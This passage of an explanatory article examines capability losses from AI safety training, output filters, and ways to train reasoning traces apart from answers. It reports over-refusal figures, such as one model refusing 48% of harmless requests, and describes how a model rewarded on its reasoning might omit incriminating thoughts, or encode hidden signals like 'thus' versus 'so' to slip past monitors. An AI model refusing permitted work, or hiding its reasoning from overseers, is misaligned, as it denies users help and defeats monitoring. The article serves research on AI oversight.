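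Few published comparisons measure the capability gap between the helpful-only and final versions of the same model. The closest well-known comparison is OpenAI's for GPT-4, whose average exam score barely changed after post-training. But a gain from helpfulness training could have hidden a loss from safety training.

### Filters and restricted access

A developer can also block dangerous answers with separate filters, without changing the model's parameters. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, have identical parameters. Fable 5.1 is available to the public with strict filters for biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 is available to vetted users with looser filters. The June releases, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also shared one underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5.1 still refuses many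 malicious requests by itself, so any safety tax in the shared parameters affects both products.

Anthropic's cybersecurity filter first uses a probe to read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and flag anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the filter uses both results to decide whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead. The filter triggered consistently on Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. Users lose Fable 5.1's advantage in cybersecurity but can still use it for other work.

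The main drawback is that filters block some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported at the June launch that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but an average doesn't show how much particular users were affected. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at first, because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. In Leike's terms, it accepted a higher performance tax to reduce the time-to-deployment tax.

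In August, Anthropic retrained the biology filter with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Users could ask about symptoms and lab results much more easily. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Fable 5.1's filters block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more readily than Opus 5's.

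Filters complicate benchmark scores in the same way as refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis received answers from the weaker model on about 8% of its tasks and included them in the overall score. Another firm, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the weaker model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The choice can make a large difference to the score. For example, if 8% of tasks are affected, and the stronger model would get 60% of them right while the weaker model gets 50%, including the weaker model's answers lowers the overall score by 0.8 points, while counting those tasks as failures lowers it by 4.8.

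Filters also use computing power. The probe should add little because the main model produces the activations anyway, and the second classifier runs only on flagged traffic. If, for illustration, that classifier used a tenth as much computing power as an ordinary answer and examined a fifth of all requests, it would add 2% to the total. Blocking an answer partway through wastes more, since a second model has to start again. Anthropic charges for the text already written and separately for the substitute's response, though it gives a credit to compensate. To discourage attacks on the filters, it also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything.

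Anthropic considers its cyber filters extremely difficult, but not impossible, to bypass. Such filters work only while the developer controls access to the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without a filter, so its developers have to build refusals into the parameters and try to limit the damage to its other abilities.

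## Can the loss be prevented or repaired?

Developers can prevent or repair much of the accuracy loss, and on some tests they have removed it entirely. Where a remedy works, preference or safety training did not have to reduce accuracy in that setting. But most remedies have drawbacks. Some make the model less safe, and others leave it refusing many harmless requests.

### Mixing in pretraining text

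The simplest remedy is to let the model keep practising its old skills during RLHF. Developers add some of the original pretraining text to the training data and reward the model for predicting it. The objective becomes

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + γ·E_pre[log π(z)]

Here z is a passage of pretraining text, E_pre is the average over such passages, and γ sets how much they count. The new term falls whenever RLHF makes the model worse at predicting these passages, which include translations, articles and code. The divergence penalty, by contrast, measures drift only on the training prompts.

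OpenAI used this method for the final version of InstructGPT. At 175 billion parameters, the model scored an average of 0.9 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD, QuAC, DROP and translation, compared with 12.0 points below without the method.

Mixing pretraining text into RLHF can only protect the skills that the text covers. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this remedy in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model. They used up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, but this was still only about 0.1% of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens. Mixing in text beat weight averaging, their preferred remedy, on reading comprehension but did worse on common-sense questions and translation. It also requires extra computing and access to the pretraining data, which few developers publish.

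### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the loss generally grew as the reward increased. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on chat conversations, then trained it on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. In each round of their main method, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model learned to imitate those answers. As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Common-sense scores rose at first, then fell.

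The researchers tried several ways to limit the damage, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights (the model's parameters) and strengthening the divergence penalty. These methods preserved more of the old skills but gave up some of the reward. The best trade-off usually came from simply averaging the weights of the models before and after RLHF:

θ = (1 − α)·θ_before + α·θ_after

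Lin and colleagues recommend setting α to 0.2, which moves each weight only a fifth of the way from its value before RLHF to its value afterwards. A weight that was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.60 afterwards would become 0.52. They report that this reduced the loss without lowering the reward.

Their explanation is that the two models may use different features of a text for similar tasks. A model that combines several features is less likely to make a mistake, because they rarely all fail together. This helps most when the tasks have a lot in common. The early layers of a network do work that nearly every task needs, such as representing words, while later layers are more specialised. Averaging only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores.

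It therefore makes sense to give different layers different values of α. Lin and colleagues divided the network into three blocks and searched for the values α₁, α₂ and α₃ that gave the highest reward while keeping their average at the chosen α. Fixing the average prevented the search from returning to the full RLHF model. Using six or nine blocks raised the reward further but lowered reading scores, probably because the search began to overfit the reward.

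They also tested the method on Zephyr-7B-β, a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. Common-sense accuracy barely changed. The gains were modest, and the researchers acknowledge that averaging did not fully eliminate the tax.

### Merging can improve accuracy and calibration

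A merged model can be more accurate than either of its source models. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged base models with their released versions. This partly reverses all of the post-training, not just RLHF. The table gives their results for Gemma 3 12B, where λ is the weight given to the released model. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and a higher safety score means less toxic output.

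| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro calibration error | IFEval (precise instructions) | Hardest MATH problems | Safety (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3% | 0.219 | 40.7% | 38.8% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 48.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 (released model) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

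At λ = 0.4, the merged model scored higher on MMLU-Pro than both the base and released models, and had less than half the released model's calibration error. The best merge of Gemma 3 27B scored 51.9%, against 49.4% for the base model and 47.8% for the released one. Merging improved on the released models by more than 4 points at these two sizes, but only marginally at smaller ones. Rescaling a model's confidence can also improve calibration, but it can't raise accuracy because it doesn't change which answer the model ranks first.

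The same merge lost nearly half of the released model's ability to follow precise instructions and about a third of its score on hard mathematics. At λ = 0.9 those skills were almost intact, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro was still 1.6 points higher than in the released model. But the safety score had already fallen from 86.4 to 58.2. Qwen2.5 7B's safety score fell similarly, from 82.8 to 58.1.

Hu and colleagues argue that merging creates no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. Their results don't fully support this, since the base version of Qwen scored slightly higher on safety (60.3) than the merged version. The argument also doesn't apply to a company that keeps its base model private. Such a company could use merging to improve accuracy and calibration, but it would need to repeat its safety tests on the merged model and probably some of the safety training.

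### Restricting what safety training can change

Developers can also try to prevent the damage by letting safety training change only what ordinary tasks don't use. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) does this separately for each layer. A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers k, by a matrix of weights W. If training changes W by Δ, the output changes by Δk. If k has two numbers and ordinary tasks use only the first, training can change the weights on the second as much as necessary without affecting those tasks.

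Real layers have thousands of inputs, so the researchers have to calculate which combinations are free. They run the model on 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks and collect each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K. From K they work out the directions that these inputs hardly use, known as the approximate null space, and build a matrix P that projects onto them. At each step, they multiply the safety gradient G (the change that training would otherwise make) by P. Since PK is close to zero, the layer's output on the examples hardly changes:

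(W − η·GP)K ≈ WK

The number η is the step size. Niu and colleagues also drop the divergence penalty, because it pulls the model back towards a less safe reference model.

The method worked well on two models that had already been through post-training. Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 7.5% of requests from HarmBench before this training and 0.2% afterwards, while its average over seven ability tests fell from 43.6 to 43.0. Qwen2.5 7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, and its ability score rose from 58.9 to 59.1. By comparison, training Llama with DPO on safety labels lowered its average by 4.7 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a divergence penalty made the models safe but considerably less capable. Adding the penalty preserved much of their ability but undid much of the safety gain.

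An exact null space would leave the model's behavior on the sampled text unchanged, but in practice the null space is approximate, so each training step can do slight damage, which can add up. The method doesn't protect skills that use directions missing from the sample. When Niu and colleagues increased the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, the models kept more of their abilities but became less safe, because safety training had fewer free directions to use. The seven ability tests didn't measure over-refusal.

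Some related methods work with the gradients of whole tasks instead of the inputs to each layer. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* removes the part of each safety update that would affect a set of reference tasks, and recalculates the protected directions every few steps. Its guarantee is only "first order", which means that it holds for very small steps. If g is the gradient of the error on a reference task, a step Δ changes that error by about

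g·Δ + ½·ΔᵀHΔ

where H describes how the gradient itself changes as the model moves. Projection makes the first term zero but leaves the second. Similarly, someone who sets off level along the side of a rounded hill and walks in a straight line will gradually end up lower.

These second-order losses are small at each step but can add up. *SAVeR²*, which also uses gradient projection, derives an upper limit of (L/2)·Σs² on the total loss, where s is the length of each step and L limits how sharply the gradient can change. If L is 2 and training takes 1,000 steps of length 0.01, the limit is 0.1, or 10 percentage points of accuracy. Taking twice as many steps, each half as long, would lower the limit to 5 points. Even then, projection protects only the tasks used to calculate the gradients.

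### Rewriting the safety data

Changing the training examples can help even if the training method stays the same. Before training the model on safety examples, Xie and colleagues had it rephrase each one in its own words, with the reasoning trace and the answer done separately. They kept the original if the rewrite was longer than 5,000 tokens or if the model commented on the rewriting task instead of doing it.

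The next table shows the results for short refusals. Safety is the average share of safe responses on three sets of harmful requests. The two accuracy columns come from slightly different sets of tests.

| Version | s1.1-7B accuracy | s1.1-7B safety | s1.1-32B accuracy | s1.1-32B safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 57.8% | 38.3% | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| Original safety data | 18.5% | 99.5% | 47.0% | 97.0% |
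| Rewritten safety data | 48.7% | 96.3% | 60.1% | 93.9% |

Rewriting recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy in the smaller model and three-fifths in the larger one, but slightly reduced safety. The researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 600 examples and varied how many were rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten, which is good evidence that the wording of the data matters. With other safety datasets, the benefit ranged from 3.4 to 21.2 points.

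The best result came from QLoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. With rewritten data, average accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.2% instead of falling, and safety rose from 38.3% to 98.7%. This result is worth replicating because the same method with the original data left all three safety scores unchanged, which suggests the comparison model had learned almost nothing.

Over-refusal is a bigger concern. The 7-billion-parameter model answered all of the harmless requests in a test called XSTest before it was trained on 1,000 of the original short refusals, but only about half of them afterward. Training on just ten examples produced a similar amount of over-refusal, along with a large safety gain. Xie and colleagues did not report XSTest results for the models trained on rewritten data, so those models' recovered accuracy may overstate how useful they are.

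### Rewarding safe reasoning

A better reward can also reduce the loss, as it did for overconfidence and persuasive mistakes. In *SAVeR²*, the model first learns from 100 examples of safe reasoning and is then trained with reinforcement learning. For harmful requests, GPT-4o scores whether the reasoning trace addresses safety, whether the trace and answer are free of harmful content, whether they agree with each other, and whether the answer gives useful advice along with the refusal. The paper calls these rewards verifiable, although they depend on a language model's judgement.

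The training also includes mathematics, coding and general problems. When a safety update would make reasoning worse, the method removes the part of the update that does so. For example, if the safety update is (1, −1) and the direction that improves reasoning is (0, 1), the method changes the update to (1, 0).

The researchers applied the method to three reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Average accuracy on five tests rose from 45.9% to 47.4% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell from 65.5% to 64.8% in the 7-billion one and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% in the 14-billion one. Their average safety scores rose from 31.0 to 82.7, 44.0 to 92.8 and 60.8 to 94.3, respectively. (The paper gives the last starting score as 65.8, but its eight individual scores average 60.8.) The 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a coding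 test, although its average accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The extra practice on mathematics and coding could also have hidden some damage from the safety training.

Over-refusal again makes the result look less impressive. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 5% of harmless requests before the safety training and 48% after it. Adding a reward for answering such requests lowered the refusal rate only to 22%. The safety scores reported for this model match those of the version that refused 48%, so its small loss of accuracy appears to come with a large loss of usefulness.

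### How the remedies compare

The table below shows how many percentage points or test points each model lost relative to its starting point. A plus sign means a gain.

| Remedy | Model | Loss without remedy | Loss with remedy | Safety before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | 12.0 | 0.9 | Not the aim |
| Averaging by block | Zephyr-7B-β | – | Regained 0.2 to 1.5 | Not the aim |
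| Merging with the base model, λ = 0.4 | Gemma 3 12B | 2.5 | +1.9 | Safety score 86.4 → 43.3 |
| Null-space projection | Llama 3 8B | 4.7 | 0.6 | Harmful answers 7.5% → 0.2% |
| Null-space projection | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.4 | +0.2 | Harmful answers 13.8% → 0.5% |
| Rewritten safety data | s1.1-7B | 39.3 | 9.1 | Safe answers 38.3% → 96.3% |
| Rewritten safety data | s1.1-32B | 21.4 | 8.3 | Safe answers 27.6% → 93.9% |
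| Safe-reasoning rewards | DeepSeek distilled model, 1.5 billion | 1.7 | +1.5 | Safety score 31.0 → 82.7 |
| Safe-reasoning rewards | DeepSeek distilled model, 7 billion | 3.8 | 0.7 | Safety score 44.0 → 92.8 |
| Safe-reasoning rewards | DeepSeek distilled model, 14 billion | 0.9 | +0.5 | Safety score 60.8 → 94.3 |
| Safe-reasoning rewards | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | – | 1.3 (MMLU only) | Safe answers 94.6% → 98.8% |

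The rows use different tests, so they can't rank the remedies. The loss without a remedy also depends on the method chosen for comparison. Null-space projection was compared with DPO on safety labels, and safe-reasoning rewards were compared with reinforcement learning with a single safety reward. Even so, the largest losses by far came from training a finished reasoning model to imitate refusals, while reinforcement learning with a single safety reward lost less than 4 points without a remedy. A developer can therefore avoid much of the safety tax by choosing a less damaging training method.

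### Do the results carry over to frontier models?

Some remedies probably work on the largest models, but how much they help is uncertain. Mixing in pretraining text worked on InstructGPT, which was among the most capable models of its time, and the method doesn't depend on a model being small. The accuracy gains from merging grew with model size, though only up to 27 billion parameters. Rewriting safety data recovered a smaller share of the loss at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and Xie and colleagues say that models of 70 billion or more still need testing.

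The DeepSeek-R1 experiment in *SAVeR²* comes closest to testing a frontier-sized model. The share of reasoning traces that handled the risks properly rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, while the MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The method can therefore run at that scale, but it did not eliminate the loss. The comparison for this model included no mathematics or coding scores, even though safety training can damage those skills badly. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and today's strongest models are far more capable.

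Frontier developers may have less damage to repair, because they can combine safety training with ordinary tasks from the start instead of adding a narrow stage at the end. But their models now carry out tasks with many steps, which none of these experiments measured. In those tasks, a loss too small to notice on a benchmark could matter a great deal. If a model completes each step correctly 99.5% of the time, and errors are independent and can't be corrected, it will finish a 100-step task about 61% of the time. If safety training lowers its per-step reliability to 99%, the completion rate falls to about 37%.

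## How can the reasoning trace be trained differently from the answer?

A developer can apply preference rewards only to the answer, teach a model to reason about safety rules in its trace, or use one model to write the trace and another to write the answer. People call all of these "separate training", but they differ greatly in how well they protect the reasoning. In a single model, rewarding the answer also changes the trace. Using separate models can prevent this if the developer doesn't train the model that writes the trace on the preference reward.

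### How a reward on the answer reaches the trace

Let x be the user's request, z the trace and y the answer. The probability that a model writes a particular trace and then a particular answer is

p(z, y|x) = p(z|x)·p(y|x, z)

If the question x is 17 × 24, p(z|x) is the probability that the model writes a particular reasoning trace z, and p(y|x, z) is the probability that it then answers "408". Each kind of training changes one or both of these probabilities.

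Suppose the judge sees only the answer, so the reward is r(x, y). Ordinary reinforcement learning still changes both factors. If the divergence penalty covers the whole output, the exact solution to the RLHF objective splits into two parts:

p*(z|x) ∝ p_ref(z|x)·E_ref[exp(r(x, y)/β)]

p*(y|x, z) ∝ p_ref(y|x, z)·exp(r(x, y)/β)

E_ref is the average over the answers that the reference model gives after trace z.

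For example, suppose a user holds a mistaken belief. In the reference model, 20% of traces discuss what the user wants to hear, and 90% of those lead to an answer that endorses the mistake. The other 80% only work through the question, and 10% of those lead to an endorsement. If judges score endorsements one point higher than corrections and β = 1, training raises the share of the first kind of trace from 20% to 35%, even though nobody graded the traces. The share of answers that endorse the mistake rises from 26% to 49%.

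If the developer could change p(y|x, z) alone, people-pleasing traces would stay at 20%, and endorsements would rise only to 38%. The bad reward would still do harm, because in both cases endorsements after a trace that just works on the question rise from 10% to 23%. The answer then contradicts sound reasoning more than twice as often.

Excluding the trace's tokens from the update means that p(z|x), the distribution over traces, is no longer trained directly, but the same parameters still produce both the trace and the answer. An update that makes a model's answers more agreeable can therefore make its traces more agreeable too.

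| Training | Effect on the trace, p(z\|x) | Effect on the answer, p(y\|x, z) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, judge scores trace and answer | Direct | Direct |
| One model, judge scores only the answer | Indirect, through the scores of the answers that follow | Direct |
| One model, trace tokens also excluded from the update | Side effects of shared parameters | Direct |
| Deliberative alignment, supervised stage | Direct, by imitation of selected traces | Direct, by imitation of selected answers |
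| Deliberative alignment, reinforcement learning stage | Indirect | Direct |
| Two models, preference reward only for the one that answers | None | Direct |

### Keeping preference rewards off the trace

OpenAI took this approach with o1, its first reasoning model, and gave oversight rather than accuracy as the reason. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, explained that OpenAI might later want to monitor the trace for signs that the model was manipulating the user. The trace would be useful for this only if the model could express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI wrote that it "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought".

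OpenAI also hid the raw trace from users, because it did not want to show them reasoning that it had not aligned. It cited user experience and competitive advantage as other considerations, and acknowledged that hiding the trace has disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it showed users a model-written summary and trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

An "unaltered" trace may still have been trained. OpenAI's o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and switch to another approach if the current one failed. It solved an average of 74% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. That training changed p(z|x) heavily, but it optimized for success at the task rather than for how the reasoning would look to a reader.

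Anthropic made a similar choice for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a reason closer to the accuracy argument. According to *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic trained the trace without its standard character training, which shapes how Claude comes across in conversation. It wanted to give the model "maximum leeway" to think whatever it needed to reach the answer. The reasoning was more detached than Claude's usual answers and contained some incorrect or half-baked thoughts. Anthropic reported no comparison with a version whose traces had character training, so it is unclear whether the extra freedom improved accuracy. Character training is also narrower than training for policy compliance, so the decision didn't necessarily keep safety training off the trace.

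Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic showed users the raw trace, partly so that they could check the model's answers. In the rare cases where the trace contained dangerous material, for example about weapons or cyberattacks, Anthropic encrypted that part and showed a notice instead. The model could still use the hidden material, which Anthropic thought might help it reach a harmless answer. This encryption changes what the user sees, but not p(z|x) or p(y|x, z).

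Suppose a user asks which cleaning products give off a toxic gas when mixed with bleach. A model trained this way might write out the chemistry in its trace, including details unsuitable for an answer, and discuss whether the user is worried about an accident. The judge scores only the answer, which might be a short warning to keep bleach away from acids and ammonia. Reinforcement learning makes such traces more likely if their technical details lead to a clear warning, and rarer if those details tend to end up in the answer and lower its score.

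### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI still has a rule against directly grading traces during reinforcement learning. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (May 2026) explains that a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning might learn to omit incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.) A new automated system had found that OpenAI had accidentally broken this rule while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw no clear decline in how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect what the model does (its "monitorability"), but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

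In September 2026, OpenAI recommended the same rule to other developers, advising them against giving automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment. According to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), the company still withholds raw traces, now also to stop outsiders from training their own models on them.

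Anthropic has a similar policy. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had still not trained on the trace (Anthropic, 2025). However, it has become less open about what users see. A forum discussion, *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, quotes an earlier system card in which Anthropic said it had chosen to summarise longer traces for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

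Anthropic has also broken its policy by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's traces to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate one had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces near the end of its training. Redwood Research suggests checking for such errors by changing the trace, leaving the rest of the output as it was, and seeing whether the reward changes. If it does, the reward depends on z as well as y.

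Redwood Research guesses that these accidents affected Anthropic's traces less than its ordinary training did. Claude does not strongly distinguish its thinking from its output and sometimes does its thinking in the output, so rewards for the output probably also affect its thinking. If so, a rule against grading traces leaves much of the problem unsolved when a single model writes both the trace and the answer.

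### Teaching a model to reason about safety rules

OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains the reasoning trace on purpose. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used the method for its o-series models, which include o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini. The method teaches a model the text of the safety rules and how to apply them, whereas ordinary safety training leaves the model to infer the rules from examples of good answers.

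The process starts with a helpful-only reasoning model. In the supervised stage, the researchers give it a request and the relevant safety rules, and ask it to cite the rules while deciding whether to comply, refuse or give a limited answer. A second model, also given the rules, reads the request, trace and answer and rates them several times. The researchers use the lowest rating, because the second model might miss a problem in any single reading, and keep only the examples that score well.

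They then delete the rules from the requests and train the original model to reproduce the traces and answers, so the model has to recall the rules itself. This makes prompts much shorter when the model is used, because the detailed policy for a single category, such as self-harm, is 5,000 to 10,000 tokens long. This stage directly changes both p(z|x) and p(y|x, z).

In the reinforcement learning stage, the judge again uses the rules to score the model's responses to safety-related requests, but the researchers hide the trace from it to reduce the risk of encouraging deceptive reasoning. The reward therefore depends only on the answer and affects the trace indirectly. OpenAI used the supervised stage for all of its o-series models and added this reward for o1 and o3-mini.

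The table compares three of these models with GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers without a reasoning trace. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

| Measure | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to difficult forbidden requests | 20% | 6.6% | 10% | 6% |
| Safety score against the most effective jailbreaks (StrongREJECT; 1 is best) | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
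| Refusals of harmless questions (XSTest) | 12% | 2.4% | 7% | 10% |
| Refusals to translate or analyse text that the user supplied | 72% | 28% | 11% | 11% |
| Refusals of other requests that OpenAI's policy allows | 31% | 13% | 16% | 17% |

The o-series models gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o and refused fewer permitted requests. The improvement was largest for requests to translate or analyse disallowed text, which the rules permit because the user already has the text. Reasoning about the rules plausibly helps most with such exceptions, where the wording of a request looks worse than its purpose.

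The o-series models also reason better than GPT-4o, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment. Guan and colleagues tested that effect more directly by training versions of o1-mini in a reduced set-up, with safety data in the supervised stage, the reinforcement learning stage, both or neither. Safety data in both stages made the model much safer than no safety data, and safety data in only one stage gave intermediate results. But safety data also increased over-refusal, so the released models' lower over-refusal may come more from better reasoning than from safety training. Scores also depend on the version of the test, since OpenAI's o1 announcement had reported 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for o1-preview on StrongREJECT.

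The o1-mini test measured safety, style and over-refusal, but not mathematics or science, so it can't show whether deliberative alignment lowers accuracy in those subjects. Any loss seems likely to be smaller than in the *Safety Tax* experiment, because the model learned from traces it had written itself and the researchers mixed in data for other capabilities. Xie and colleagues found that putting safety data in a model's own words recovered much of the lost accuracy.

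Given the question about bleach, a model trained this way would work out in the trace which rule applies. OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour forbids instructions that facilitate wrongdoing, but a person who wants to avoid a toxic gas isn't planning any, so the model would answer with the warning. If the user asked how to fill a neighbour's flat with the gas, the model would identify the intended harm in the trace and refuse. In the o1-mini tests, traces referred to the correct policy for 75% of requests that the model should refuse, compared with 27% without safety training.

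### Does deliberative alignment contradict the o1 announcement?

Taken literally, the o1 announcement conflicts with how OpenAI trained o1-preview, the model released with it. The announcement ruled out training policy compliance onto the trace, but it also credited OpenAI's safety results to teaching the model its rules and how to reason about them. Guan and colleagues state that their method directly optimises the trace during supervised fine-tuning, and they used that stage for o1-preview.

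One way to reconcile the two passages is to distinguish reasoning about a rule from obeying it. In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, o1 decodes a disguised request for payment methods that the police can't track, writes out the forbidden question in full, and then decides to refuse. OpenAI had trained the answer to avoid such material but had not trained the trace in the same way. But the judge that selected the training examples rated both the quality of the trace and how well the response followed the rules, so the selected traces were not simply the reasoning that the model would have produced without the rules.

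The two passages are more consistent if the announcement's claim covers only reinforcement learning. OpenAI hid traces from the safety judge at that stage, and its 2026 policy explicitly concerns grading during reinforcement learning. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI still says that reasoning helps its models follow specific guidelines. Its traces are therefore best described as free from direct preference rewards during reinforcement learning, not as free from safety training.

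### Separate models for the trace and the answer

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who formerly worked at OpenAI, proposed dividing the work between two models. The "Shoggoth", named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, does the reasoning, and the "Face" reads the trace and writes the answer. A third model, the paraphraser, rewords the trace before the Face sees it. If z′ is the reworded trace, the probability of a particular sequence is

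p_S(z|x)·p_P(z′|z)·p_F(y|x, z′)

The letters S, P and F stand for the three models. The Shoggoth learns to write traces that lead to good results, but developers do no alignment training on those traces. The Face learns to give answers that people like and that follow the developer's rules. In forum comments on the proposal, the researcher Abram Demski discusses a version in which developers train only the Face.

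The two models need separate weights so that training one doesn't change the other. If a judge penalises the Face for an answer that is too blunt, the update changes only the parameters behind p_F, and the Shoggoth still writes each trace with the same probability as before. In a single model, training on the answer can change the traces even if the traces are never graded.

Even with separate weights, the Shoggoth learns to write traces that help the Face please people if developers reward it when people like the Face's answers. A single model learns to do the same. Demski warns that the Shoggoth could learn to plan in ways that help a deceptive Face, even though nobody trained the trace itself to deceive. One way to avoid this is to train the Shoggoth only with verifiable rewards and use human preferences only for the Face. This is straightforward in mathematics and programming, where software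 can check the answers, but many ordinary requests have no automatic check.

The Face can be much weaker than the Shoggoth. One participant in the discussion suggests Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, might be good enough. The hope is that a weak Face couldn't plan an elaborate deception by itself, so any plan would have to appear in the trace, where people could find it.

The paraphraser deals with a different problem, which is that training the Shoggoth for good results encourages any pattern in its text that helps, whether or not people can understand it. For example, the Shoggoth might come to write "thus" when the user would probably accept a weak answer and "so" when the user would probably check it, and the Face might learn to respond to the difference. Demski argues that rewarding the trace for being understandable wouldn't remove this pattern, because the trace would already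 look normal. A paraphraser that chose between "thus" and "so" at random would remove it.

For this to work, the paraphraser must know many ways of expressing the same idea, and the Shoggoth must not be able to steer its choices through wording. The paraphraser must also preserve the meaning. It could safely replace "thus", but changing "at least 5" to "about 5" might ruin a calculation. A comment on *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* proposes a stricter version that rewrites each sentence as the model produces it and replaces any ambiguous, ungrammatical or nonsensical sentence with the word "REMOVED". This would block more hidden channels, but could also delete reasoning that is merely terse. Demski mentions penalising the Shoggoth during training if rewording its trace changes the result, which would avoid the need for a permanent paraphraser.

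Rewording a long trace takes a lot of computation. If the trace has 2,000 tokens and the answer 300, a single model generates 2,300 tokens, while the three models together generate 4,300, or 87% more. Using smaller models for the paraphraser and the Face would reduce the computation.

When a user asks about bleach, the Shoggoth might describe the reactions in full, the paraphraser would reword the description, and the Face would turn it into a short warning. Judges would see and reward only the warning, and that reward would train only the Face. If the user wanted to gas a neighbour, a Shoggoth without safety training might work out a complete plan. The Face would then have to refuse after reading the plan, and anyone who obtained the trace would have the plan anyway. People disagree about whether a more candid trace is worth that risk. Demski likes the design as an experiment but not as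 a safety method for deployed systems.

### Traces without preference training and models without safety training

Proposals to use "unfiltered" reasoning can refer to a model that has had safety training but no preference reward on its trace, or to a reasoning model with no safety training at all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace had no character training, but the same model wrote the answers and had learned to refuse dangerous requests. That training could easily affect its reasoning, for example by making it stop thinking about a chemistry problem that resembles a dangerous one. A model without safety training is less likely to stop in this way, so it offers a better chance of avoiding the safety tax, but its traces can also contain much more dangerous material.

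Even a model without safety training refuses some harmful requests. Guan and colleagues trained a version of o1-mini without safety data, and it refused 44% of jailbreak prompts translated into other languages, compared with 68% for the version with full safety training. They note that such a model's pretraining data includes some safety-related text. The model also differs greatly from a base model because it has learned to follow instructions and reason at length.

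Developers can also train a trace directly without using human preferences. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, which is the average of

log p(y|x, z) − log p(y|x)

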